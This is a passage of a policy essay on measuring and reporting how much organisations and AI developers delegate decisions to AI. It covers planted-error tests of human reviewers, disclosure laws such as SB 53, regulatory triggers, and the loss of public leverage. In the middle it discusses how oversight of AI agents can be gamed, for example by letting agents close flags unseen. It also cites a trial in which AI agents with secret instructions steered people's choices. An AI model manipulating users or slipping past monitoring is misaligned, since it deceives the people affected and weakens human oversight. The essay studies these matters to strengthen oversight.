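Officials who follow the software in 98 per cent of cases may be checking its recommendations carefully or hardly reading them. Suppose the software is wrong in 200 of the 10,000 large claims. Careful officials would correct those 200 errors and accept the other recommendations. Careless officials might approve almost everything unread and reject 200 recommendations only because those claimants complained. If the complaints were unrelated to the errors, these officials would correct only about four errors by chance (2 per cent of 200). Both offices would have an agreement rate of 98 per cent, but in the careless one 196 of the software's errors would stand, affecting about €1.8 million of claims.

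Testers could tell the two offices apart by slipping 100 invented claims with wrong recommendations into the officials' normal work. The careful officials should reject nearly all of them, and the careless ones about two. Pistillo and colleagues propose a version of this test for the most consequential decisions at AI companies. They point out that American regulators already use similar tests. Airport security staff see images of fictitious weapons on their live X-ray screens, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the regulator already knows. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work after the automated monitors.

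The test can also estimate how many real errors get through. If officials catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, they probably catch about 60 per cent of the real ones too. Suppose all 200 of their real rejections were correct:

total real errors ≈ 200 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 333

About 133 wrong recommendations would then have become decisions. This estimate holds only if planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Catching a claim for €9 million from someone entitled to €900 would be little evidence that reviewers catch subtler errors, so testers need to plant errors of varying difficulty.

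They also need to count how often officials reject sound recommendations, since an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Officials may be more careful when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate how careful they usually are. As with the environmental auditors in Gujarat, the figures would be more believable if someone other than the agency chose the errors and scored the answers. Officials may do poorly because they have three minutes per file, or no access to the documents that would reveal the mistake, rather than because they are lazy.

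An agency could estimate how often the software's recommendation changes officials' decisions by hiding it in a random sample of cases. Suppose officials agree with the software in 85 per cent of cases when its recommendation is hidden, and in 98 per cent when they can see it. Seeing the recommendation then changes at least 13 decisions in every 100. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the agency would also have to check which answers were right.

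Without such a comparison, high agreement is hard to interpret even in an experiment. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. We can't tell how many of those choices the agents changed without knowing how often people would have picked the same option on their own.

### Does more delegation mean less control?

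An organisation can delegate more decisions without losing control of them. Programmers once wrote instructions for each step a processor took, but now use languages that leave most of those steps to other software. Chan and colleagues use this example to show that automation can let people produce more complex work that still does roughly what they intended.

They suggest looking instead at the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much people achieve. Automation can narrow the gap by freeing staff to check results, leaving detailed logs, or making fewer mistakes than people. It can widen the gap by producing more work than anyone can check, or by prompting the company to dismiss the staff who could have checked it. Staff who no longer do the work may also forget how to recognise a mistake.

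Suppose two agencies each let software decide 90 per cent of their claims. At the first, officials write the rules, recheck 2,000 automatic decisions a month and could go back to deciding claims by hand within a week. The second bought its system from a supplier that won't reveal the rules, and has dismissed the officials who knew how to assess a claim. Both would report 90 per cent, but only the second has lost control. A low figure can also mislead if software picks the cases that people decide, as in border checks.

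The share of delegated decisions is therefore a poor measure of lost influence on its own. It is still worth collecting, because it shows where to look for that loss, and because an agency can more easily keep experienced officials than rebuild a team after dismissing it. A report would measure human influence much better if it also gave the results of planted-error tests, the number of automatic decisions that people later reversed, and the number of staff who could do the work unaided.

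A harder problem is that most of these measures record automation only after it has happened. Chan and colleagues warn that the last step in automation can matter far more than its size suggests. If AI does 99 per cent of the tasks in a research project and a person chooses its direction, automating that choice raises the automated share by one percentage point but removes the only person who could have stopped the project.

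## Who would act on a report of delegated decisions?

Figures on delegation affect an organisation's behaviour only if someone with power over it uses them. No government has run a delegation-reporting mandate long enough for anyone to evaluate it, so forecasts of how one would work are inferred from other disclosure laws. The table assesses three possible designs against the conditions that determined whether those laws worked.

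| | Annual public figure from ordinary firms | Public statement by government agencies | Confidential report from AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main user | Customers, workers, investors | Auditors, legislators, journalists, lawyers | A regulator |
| Decision it would enter | Where to buy, work or invest | Which systems to audit, fund or challenge in court | Whether to inspect, set conditions or order a shutdown |
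| Sanction | Lost custom, but perhaps a higher share price | Court defeat, budget cuts, embarrassment | Fines; shutdown orders if legislators agree |
| Check on accuracy | None unless the law adds one | State auditors | Outside verifiers with access to the company |
| Cheapest way to game it | Pay someone to approve the software's decisions | Classify the software as advice | Let AI agents close cases that staff would have reviewed |
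| Closest evidence | New York's layoff form and hiring law | Algorithm registers | State goals for toxic releases; Gujarat's auditors |

*Three designs for reporting delegation. The entries are predictions based on the regimes in the last row.*

### A public figure for ordinary firms

Suppose a law made insurers state on each renewal notice the share of claims decided by software alone. A customer who read "70 per cent" would not learn whether the software pays valid claims. Some customers would dislike the figure, and others might welcome faster payment.

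Suppose one insurer has a million customers and 5 per cent of them notice the figure. If one in ten of those leaves, the insurer loses 5,000 customers, which costs it €200,000 a year at €40 profit each. Having staff decide the claims again would cost €6 million, so the insurer won't do it. Three clerks who approve the software's decisions in batches would cost €150,000 and cut the published figure to zero. The insurer saves €50,000, and claimants get the same decisions as before.

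Investors may instead reward a high figure. Companies already tell shareholders that AI has let them cut staff, so reporting that they delegate many decisions could raise the share price even if it annoys customers. Few firms have disclosed anything under the New York schemes, which is consistent with this pessimism but doesn't prove it, because nobody knows how many firms had something to disclose.

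A more useful report would give the number of refusals that staff overturned on review, and would go to the insurance regulator as well as the public. A regulator can compare insurers, ask for files and attach conditions to a licence. This suggestion is an inference from American mortgage records, which influenced banks because community groups could take the records to a regulator.

### A public statement by government agencies

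People who claim benefits can't switch to another agency, so pressure on the agency has to come from auditors, legislators and courts. Evidence from existing registers shows that auditors and researchers use them, while legislators mostly respond by asking for more disclosure. Robodebt continued for almost three years after the public knew how it worked. A statement on delegation would probably need a fixed consequence and a date on which someone has to act on it, such as the day of the vote on the agency's budget.

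Suppose an agency's software refuses 40,000 claims a year, and the law suspends automatic refusals if more than 3 per cent are wrong. The state auditor picks 400 refusals at random, has experienced officials decide them afresh, and finds 24 errors, or 6 per cent:

standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

The result is 2.5 standard errors above the limit, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. About 2,400 people were probably wrongly refused. Counting successful appeals would be cheaper but less reliable, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

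The easiest way for an agency to avoid disclosure is to say that officials make the decisions and the software only advises them. The law could close this gap by counting a decision as delegated whenever it follows the software's recommendation, and by letting the auditor include such decisions in the sample. Agencies will also want to withhold details of fraud checks from the public, but auditors could still read them.

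*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments share key information about their own AI systems with the public, such as model specifications, which describe how a model should behave. These documents would help a lawyer argue that a system had broken its own rules, but they would not show how often officials overrule it.

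### Confidential reports by AI developers

In theory, reporting by AI developers fits the conditions best, because there are few companies to watch and a regulator can employ specialists to read the reports. Most of the proposed legislation also concerns these companies.

The main American model is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of those internal risks. The public can't request these summaries. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't require companies to disclose what share of their research or decisions they have delegated to AI.

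SB 53 was a compromise that followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. Legislators removed independent audits from SB 53 too, and raised its revenue threshold for large developers to $500 million, according to a California Assembly (2025) analysis. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls SB 53 "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control".

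New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a similar law. In Europe, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to share a safety report on each model with the EU's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues object that model reports cover single models at release and not how a company organises its research. Chan and Winter conclude that current mandatory frameworks either cover internal research use inadequately or don't specify which indicators companies must report.

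| Vehicle | What it asks about internal AI use | Who sees it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | How the company manages catastrophic risk; summaries of its assessments | Framework public, summaries for the state | In force |
| RAISE Act | Safety protocols and incidents; no set measure of delegation | Public and state | Starts January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | A safety report on each model | EU AI Office | Companies choose whether to sign |
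| California Government Operations Agency | Computing power spent on automating AI development; automation levels | Verifiers' full findings go to the state | Recommendation |
| Chan and Winter's paper | Extent of automation, AI's part in high-stakes decisions, oversight, incidents | Governments and outside auditors | Proposal |
| Apollo Research | Planted-error tests, review times, automation by task, reserved decisions | Governments, public safety reports, or both | Proposal |

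*Existing and proposed ways to report delegation inside AI companies.*

The proposals in the California Government Operations Agency's report of 16 November 2026 would have the most effect, because they would let the regulator act on the information. The state could order emergency shutdowns and limit the use of AI to design AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The report also recommends mandatory reporting similar to the automation levels that Anthropic published voluntarily, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Licensed verifiers would test companies throughout development and give the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

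None of this is law yet. In late November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted passed within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The verifiers will take longer to put in place, since the state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming one (Asianet Newsable, *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). A reporting duty that began before the verifiers were in place would rely on the companies' own figures.

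#### How often should they report?

Companies would have to report often for a regulator to act in time. Chan and Winter examine an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves AI compresses years of progress into months. They estimate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation if historical returns to research effort held and no other bottleneck emerged, but they stress that the data are limited.

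At that pace, an annual report would arrive after as much progress as now takes ten years. SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent, according to the California Assembly analysis. Fifteen days would then bring as much progress as about five months do now, and the 48-hour limit proposed by the Government Operations Agency would allow for about three weeks' worth.

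### Which figures should trigger action?

A regulator that receives a figure may do nothing if it doesn't know how to respond. The evidence for setting thresholds in advance comes from older disclosure regimes. Refineries cut toxic releases more in states that set numerical goals, and water suppliers responded to reports that compared their results with legal limits. No one has tested a threshold for delegated decisions, so applying this evidence to them is an inference.

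Pistillo and colleagues suggest using the time people take to review flagged behaviour as a warning sign. Suppose an incident produces 5,000 flags and staff can review 50 a week, roughly the number Anthropic's staff examine now. Reviewing them all would take nearly two years. A company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but agents would keep working in the meantime.

They don't propose trigger levels. A regulator could set them along these lines:

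- If reviewers miss more than an agreed share of planted errors, the company must add reviewers or run fewer agents.
- If the queue of flagged cases exceeds a week's work, the company may not start more agents until it clears the queue.
- If AI leads every task in a line of research, an outside auditor examines that line.
- If an agent takes a decision reserved for people, the company stops the work and reports it within 48 hours.

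The last trigger is probably the easiest to enforce, because it depends on a single event rather than a percentage. It needs a common list of reserved decisions, which doesn't exist. Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes committing large amounts of computing power to a project but omits relaxing the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a federal body, to develop the reporting standard, and suggest it could also list reserved decisions.

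Any trigger gives companies a reason to game it. The easiest way to shorten the queue is to let AI agents close flags that no person has seen, so Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report those cases separately. A company might also test only its best-monitored platform, so the verifier has to choose the sample and plant the errors.

Chan and Winter go further and suggest that governments consider conditions for continued development, such as adequate monitoring or a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers to slow every company except a favoured one. Fixed triggers leave officials less room to do this than broad discretion would. As further safeguards, the California proposal would require the state to have compelling evidence for a shutdown order, use the least restrictive measure that works, and lift the order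 once the danger passed. The order would take effect at once, but a company could ask a court to suspend it.

### Public or confidential?

The mine safety results are part of the case for public reporting, because citations and injuries fell once companies had to tell investors facts that were already online. A wider audience also matters when the regulator is unwilling to act. Officials had legal advice against Robodebt's method in 2014, and keeping that advice private protected the scheme. AI regulators answer to politicians too, some of whom want faster development.

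In the Gujarat experiment, plants cut their pollution even though the audits went only to the regulator, which supports confidential reporting. But the audits worked because the regulator could enforce legal limits on pollution, and there are no enforceable limits yet on delegating decisions to AI.

Companies might also report more frankly if their reports were confidential. In their March paper on measurement, Chan and colleagues rate information on AI's part in high-stakes decisions as highly sensitive because it reveals strategy. They note that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. When results aren't sensitive, companies will probably publish strong ones but may leave out weak ones. Companies seem likely to tell a regulator more than they would tell the public, but nobody has tested this for delegation.

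Chan and colleagues suggest publishing industry-wide totals as a compromise. With so few companies, a total can hide the company that matters. If AI makes 10 per cent of the major research decisions at three companies and 70 per cent at a fourth, the average across the four is 25 per cent.

A better split would be to publish the definitions, each company's list of reserved decisions, its planted-error results and whether it has crossed a trigger. Details of experiments, computing budgets and weaknesses in monitoring would go only to the regulator and its verifiers. The public could then see that a company had crossed a trigger and ask why the regulator hadn't acted.

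### Objections and replies

#### Trade secrets

Companies will say that these reports expose their research plans, which is a good argument against publishing everything but not against showing it to a regulator. The EU Court of Justice already takes this approach to trade secrets in credit scoring. Letting companies decide what to withhold would probably work less well, judging by the heavy redactions in the main outside assessment of an AI company so far.

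Verifiers with full access need protection from pressure by the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies to get more work. The Government Operations Agency asks the state to consider assigning auditors itself, as the Gujarat researchers did. Chan and Winter also suggest placing auditors permanently inside some companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants.

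#### Burden

In comments on California's AI rules in general, BSA (2026), a trade group for software companies, argues that duplicated or unclear rules could slow the adoption of AI and discourage investment. Fixed definitions would partly address this concern, since a company could send the same report to several states. AI developers already keep many of the records needed for such a report, such as what agents may do without permission.

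The objection is stronger for ordinary firms. A small shop that uses software to reorder stock would have to count decisions that nobody needs to know about. A mandate could exempt the shop by covering only large firms, and only decisions about people, such as those on hiring, credit and insurance claims. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what even this narrower mandate would cost.

#### Figures that impress investors

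Publishing the share of decisions that companies delegate to AI could reward those that delegate most. There is evidence that companies present automation to investors as an achievement, but none yet that a mandated figure would raise share prices. The best response is to publish results that a company can improve only by keeping effective control. For example, a company could boast that its reviewers catch 90 per cent of planted errors, but not if it had automated review badly. American authorities have also pursued companies that made exaggerated claims about their AI to investors, so false claims carry some risk.

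#### Averages that set a norm

If the average developer lets AI lead 40 per cent of its research, one at 10 per cent may conclude that it is falling behind. The electricity experiments suggest that people can drift towards a published average, but it is an inference that companies would do the same. Companies also have a commercial reason to raise a low figure. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude's working sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person, so a developer with a low figure could think it is working more slowly than it needs to.

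Regulators could publish each company's results against a limit and leave out the average. But companies can move toward a limit too, as the cluster of Los Angeles restaurants at exactly 90 points showed, and a cautious developer might delegate more once it knew how much the law allowed. Graded duties would weaken that incentive by requiring more frequent tests and more outside auditors at each step up in delegation, not only when a company crossed the limit.

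## Can transparency help people who are losing economic and political leverage?

Every design for reporting delegated decisions assumes that someone outside the organisation can make it respond. Users do this by withholding something the organisation needs, such as their business, labour, taxes or votes. Disclosure helps them decide when to use that leverage and what to demand, but it may do little for people who never had much leverage or are losing it.

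### Why institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could cause most people to lose economic and political leverage. In their account, people influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because governments and companies can't function without them. A government that depends on taxes gains from having educated, productive citizens, so it has a reason to build schools. An army that recruits from the population can't treat that population too badly. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police.

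If AI systems do most of the work, people's economic and political influence weakens. Kulveit and his co-authors compare the result to rentier states, whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue. These governments tax citizens lightly, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can pay the elite and the army to stay loyal.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the profits from AI to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes.

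There are reasons to doubt this prediction. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. People could also live on income from shares or land, although the paper cites Beren Millidge's reply that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists despite starting out much richer. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes its citizens heavily. Its history suggests that rights people win while they have leverage can outlast some of the conditions that produced them.

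A strike shows how automation could reduce the value of information. Suppose 500 clerks process orders that earn a company €100,000 a day. They learn from a mandatory report that the company's scheduling software denies them legal rest breaks. Fixing it would cost €400,000, so they strike for ten days. If all the work stops, the company loses €1 million and would have done better to fix the software. If AI can do 80 per cent of the clerks' work, the strike costs much less:

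10 × €100,000 × (1 − 0.8) = €200,000

Once AI can do more than 60 per cent of the clerks' work, a ten-day strike costs the company less than the repair. The company can then put off the repair, even though the clerks know just as much as before and are just as angry. In the pressure comparison, more people noticing a fault does not help if none of them can impose a cost on the company.

### Patients who can't punish a clinic

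The closest evidence comes from people who never had much leverage, since nobody can yet study people who have lost theirs to AI. The best-known experiments took place in rural Ugandan clinics. In the mid-2000s, about half the staff of a typical clinic were absent on any given day, and patients waited more than two hours.

Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, tested whether report cards could help villagers influence their local clinics. Local organisations brought the cards to the communities served by 25 clinics, chosen at random from 50. The cards compared each clinic with others and with national standards, and listed what patients were entitled to. Villagers and staff met separately, then together, and agreed on a plan. A year later, these communities were monitoring their clinics more closely.

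Staff absence fell by 13 percentage points, from 47 per cent, according to *Community-Based Monitoring of Primary Healthcare Providers in Uganda*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Around the clinics with report cards, 97 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five, compared with 144 around the other clinics. Four years later the death rate was still 23 per cent lower.

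A second trial held the same meetings without the report cards. Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson (2017), in *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring*, found that this cheaper version had no impact on the quality of care or on health. J-PAL explains that villagers with report cards planned around problems that staff or patients could fix, such as absence and opening hours. Villagers without cards mostly asked for things neither group could provide, such as more funding. This is good evidence that specific facts make meetings more useful, but only about a dozen clinics held meetings without cards, too few to rule out a modest benefit from the meetings alone.

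#### The larger follow-up

In *Can Citizen Pressure Be Induced to Improve Public Service Provision?*, Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2026) replicated the first trial as closely as they could, with 187 clinics in 16 districts and 7,288 households. Village meetings drew about 100 people on average. Organisers returned every six months to check whether villagers and staff had kept their promises.

Twenty months after the first meetings, villagers monitored staff no more closely than villagers elsewhere. They did not use the clinics more, and their children were no healthier. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small improvements in these outcomes.

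Treatment did get slightly better, by 0.07 standard deviations. For example, clinics in the programme were 5.9 percentage points less likely to have run out of important medicines in the previous three months. Since villagers were not applying more pressure, Raffler and colleagues conclude that the programme directly changed how staff behaved, perhaps because staff felt watched or learned that other clinics did better.

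Part of the reason the villagers did not press harder may be that fewer than one household in five had heard of the meetings. The researchers put more weight on how hard it is to mobilise people who expect little from their government. Villagers also couldn't tell whether a shortage was the nurse's fault or the ministry's, and they had no obvious way to punish a bad clinic. Clinic staff work for the state and care is officially free, so a nurse probably loses nothing and has less work when a patient stays away.

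Local health officials do have authority over the staff, and organisers invited them to the meetings. Where officials attended, the improvement in treatment nearly doubled. Villagers were no more active in those places, so staff were probably reacting to the officials. But the officials chose which meetings to attend, and they may have picked clinics that were easier to improve.

#### Why did the trials disagree?

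Raffler and her co-authors think the main reason is that Uganda's under-five death rate had roughly halved between the two trials, which left fewer deaths that a slightly better clinic could prevent. Similar trials elsewhere fit this pattern.

| Trial | Started | Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | More pressure from citizens | More use of clinics | Better treatment | Fewer child deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
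| Indonesia | 2015 | 28 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Tanzania | 2015 | 59 | No | No | No | Not reported |
| Uganda, follow-up | 2014 | 59 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Uganda, first trial | 2004 | 117 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sierra Leone | 2012 | 145 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

*Significant effects in five clinic trials, from Raffler and colleagues. Death rates are national. The table omits a sixth trial, in India, because the paper gives two different accounts of its effect on child deaths.*

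The Indonesian and Tanzanian trials were part of the Transparency for Development programme, which encouraged villagers to draw up their own plans for improving the care of mothers and newborns. The researchers, including Archon Fung, who helped coin the term "targeted transparency", found no effect on any health outcome in either country.

Chance may also have inflated the first Ugandan result, because with only 50 clinics an estimate had to be large to be statistically significant. The follow-up, with nearly four times as many clinics, is the better guide to what such a programme would do now.

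The table also shows that villagers put more pressure on clinics only in the first Ugandan trial. In Sierra Leone, child deaths fell, apparently because more people went to the clinic. People with little leverage can still benefit from information that helps them make their own choices, such as where to take a sick child. Such information won't help someone whose claim for benefits was refused by software, because only the agency can reverse the decision.

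### Voters and the officials above them

Thad Dunning and colleagues found no overall evidence that telling voters how politicians had performed changed how they voted or whether they voted. Information might have been expected to help voters more, because they have a formal way to punish poor performance. The finding comes from seven coordinated trials in six countries, published together in 2019, in which organisations without party ties gave voters the information before an election. The researchers had agreed in advance how to combine the results, which stopped them from emphasising whichever trials succeeded.

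Other research suggests that transparency works better when politicians face competition. Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch found in 2018 that Ugandan politicians did better work when researchers circulated information about their performance to voters, but only in competitive constituencies. Many Ugandan elections are not competitive. Raffler and colleagues calculate that sub-county councillors, who help to oversee the clinics, won by an average of 52 percentage points in 2011. A councillor with that margin can lose the support of a few hundred angry patients and still be re-elected.

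Jonathan Fox's 2015 review of such programmes, *Social Accountability*, found more promising results from "strategic" programmes than from "tactical" ones. Tactical programmes mostly give people information in the hope that they will act. Strategic programmes also help people organise, and they strengthen the government's ability to respond.

The later Ugandan trial falls between Fox's categories because it brought villagers together but gave them no power over staff. Fox would predict both its disappointing results and the larger improvement where officials attended. But his evidence is limited because researchers can seldom assign a whole strategy at random, and the places that adopt one may already have responsive governments.

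### Who gained from the toxic-release figures?

Leverage also varies within rich countries. The Toxics Release Inventory lets any American look up a local factory's toxic releases, but richer communities are better able to use what they find. They can pay for campaigns and lawyers, and their residents may be more confident that a company or a state official will listen.

The inventory covers enough years to show who benefited from the clean-up. We can rank American counties by income per person in 1980 and divide them into four groups with equal populations. Between 1987–1999 and 2000–2012, releases to the air fell by 68 per cent in the richest group and by 18 per cent in the poorest, whose share of national releases rose from 44 to 52 per cent.

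In pounds, however, the two groups improved by about the same amount:

poorest: 10.5 − 8.6 = 1.9 billion pounds

richest: 2.9 − 0.9 = 2.0 billion pounds

The percentages differ so much because the poorest counties started with over three times as much pollution. By the later period they had nine times as much. The gains look roughly equal if we measure how much pollution people stopped breathing, but factories in poor areas fell further behind those elsewhere.

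The gap is smaller when chemicals are weighted by the danger they pose. By that measure, releases fell by about a third in the poorest counties and by about 70 per cent in the richest.

Part of the difference comes from changes in industry. In the richest counties, plants that opened after 1987 released only about a third as much per year as plants that closed, while in the poorest, new plants were about as dirty as those that closed. But plants that operated throughout also cut their releases more in rich areas, by about 62 per cent compared with 46 per cent in the poorest. Differences in state laws explain only some of the gap, since in 23 of the 25 states with the most polluting plants, releases fell by a larger percentage in the richer half of the state's counties.

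Cuts were also larger in urban areas, and allowing for this roughly halves the estimated effect of income. Equal access to information did not produce equal improvement, but the figures can't show that disclosure itself widened the gap, because no similar set of counties went without the inventory. A regulator who relied on residents' complaints might well hear most often from the places that least needed help.

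### What happens when workers can see each other's pay?

Most workers still have leverage over their employers, because they can threaten to leave. When laws require employers to disclose pay, the information can change how employers bargain as well as how workers do.

Pay transparency laws often narrow the pay gap between men and women. Morten Bennedsen and colleagues studied a 2006 Danish law that made larger firms report pay by sex. The gap shrank by about 2 percentage points, or 13 per cent, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly. In Canada, Michael Baker and colleagues found that laws requiring disclosure of the salaries of well-paid university staff cut the gap by 20 to 40 per cent.

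A pay gap can narrow without anyone earning more. In *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, Zoë Cullen and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson studied American state laws that protected workers' right to ask about their colleagues' pay. After the laws took effect, wages fell by about 2 per cent, or $1,000 a year for someone earning $50,000.

Their explanation is that openness makes it costly to give one person a rise. Suppose a firm employs 20 people at €20 an hour, and one of them asks for €24 because she has another offer. If pay is secret, the firm can agree at a cost of €4 an hour. If everyone can see her pay and would demand the same, agreeing costs €80 an hour:

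20 × €4 = €80

The firm refuses, and she knows it is not bluffing. Her colleagues earn no more than before, the pay gap disappears, and the average wage is €20 instead of €20.20.

Wages fell less where individual workers had little power to bargain for themselves, for example because a union negotiated for everyone. Those workers had less to lose from openness about pay because they could not have won private rises anyway. A union can also use the figures in its own negotiations, although that depends on its strength.

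The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency links disclosure to collective action. An employer that must report and finds a pay gap of at least 5 per cent between men and women doing comparable work has to review its pay together with workers' representatives, unless it can justify the gap or fixes it within six months. Member states had until June 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is no good evidence yet on whether the directive raises women's pay or only holds men's down.

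The American result is a warning for laws about AI. If a company disclosed that software can already do 80 per cent of its clerks' work, the clerks would learn that automation threatens their jobs, but investors would also learn that the company could survive a strike. Workers would gain more from learning, while the company still needs them, what it plans to automate next.

### What could transparency still do?

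#### Nothing without power

On the most pessimistic view, disclosure can't help people who have no way to impose consequences. The later Ugandan trial and the voter trials support this, and so does Robodebt, which continued long after it was exposed.

But the clinic staff in Uganda improved a little without any extra pressure from patients. Raffler and her co-authors expect such gains to fade once staff realise they won't be punished, but the improvement in treatment was 0.06 standard deviations after 8 months and 0.07 when the trial ended after 20. The organisers' regular visits may have kept it going. Even if it lasted, an effect this small would not replace the influence that people now have as workers and taxpayers.

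#### A tool for organising early

Another view is that people should use disclosure while institutions still need them, to win rights that will outlast their leverage. Examples include the contract that nurses at Montefiore won by striking and European platform workers' right to collective notice.

Someone still has to enforce the right later. A union can lose a clause when its contract comes up for renewal, and a parliament can repeal a law. The Digital Omnibus shows how soon governments can reconsider such rights. Rights are probably safer when changing them requires several institutions to agree, but that only slows their removal.

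Disclosure can also come too late to help workers. A company that plans to automate has good reason to keep quiet until it no longer needs its staff, so workers need to be told when it buys or tests the system.

#### An alarm for stronger allies

Disclosure can also work by alerting others with power, such as a court, a regulator or a newspaper. Most recorded successes, from mortgage lending to the end of Robodebt, depended on such allies.

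This is the best-supported of the three views, but it has two weaknesses. Allies have limited time and may not help the people who need it most, as the pollution figures for poor counties suggest. They could also become less willing to help. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state may lose its reasons to serve people, and regulators and courts are part of the state. Newspapers depend on readers or advertisers, so they too may lose interest in people with little money to spend.

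The long-term problem is therefore to keep the allies dependent on the people they protect. It would help to give workers' organisations a legal right to sue and funding that neither the employer nor the government controls. Auditors with fixed duties would also help, because they would investigate without a campaign to prompt them.

### What evidence would settle the dispute?

The simplest test would be another clinic trial in which researchers randomly choose which meetings officials attend. If disclosure works through stronger allies, treatment should improve more where officials attend, but if it works by making staff feel watched or ashamed, treatment should improve about the same amount whether or not officials attend.

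The results of the later Ugandan trial suggest how large this trial would have to be. Its estimate of 0.07 standard deviations had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.018 to 0.122, which implies a standard error of about:

(0.122 − 0.018) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.027

If officials do double the effect, adding another 0.07, a trial of the same size would detect the difference about three times in four. Every clinic would hold the meetings, and half would also have an official present. Researchers could add a third group in which villagers can withhold part of the clinic's funding or a staff bonus. If that group did best, a lack of power, rather than of information or organisation, had probably held the villagers back.

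Researchers could test the case for organising early by studying Europe's slow adoption of the Platform Work Directive. Some countries are giving workers' representatives notice of algorithms sooner than others, so a difference-in-differences study could compare account closures and pay. The most informative comparison would be between jobs that software can soon take over and jobs that it can't. If notice helps only workers who are hard to replace, information adds little once leverage has gone. If easily replaced workers also keep the protections they won, early organising can make up for some of the lost leverage. The countries that adopt the directive first may also have stronger unions, which could distort the comparison.

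The claim about states is the hardest to test. Researchers could collect cases in which an audit or a newspaper revealed that a government had wronged a large group of people, and record how long the government took to put it right. If Kulveit and his co-authors are correct, governments that depend less on taxing their citizens' work should take longer. Oil-rich states would provide some of the cases, but many were undemocratic before they found oil, and in the most repressive ones no newspaper would report the wrong.
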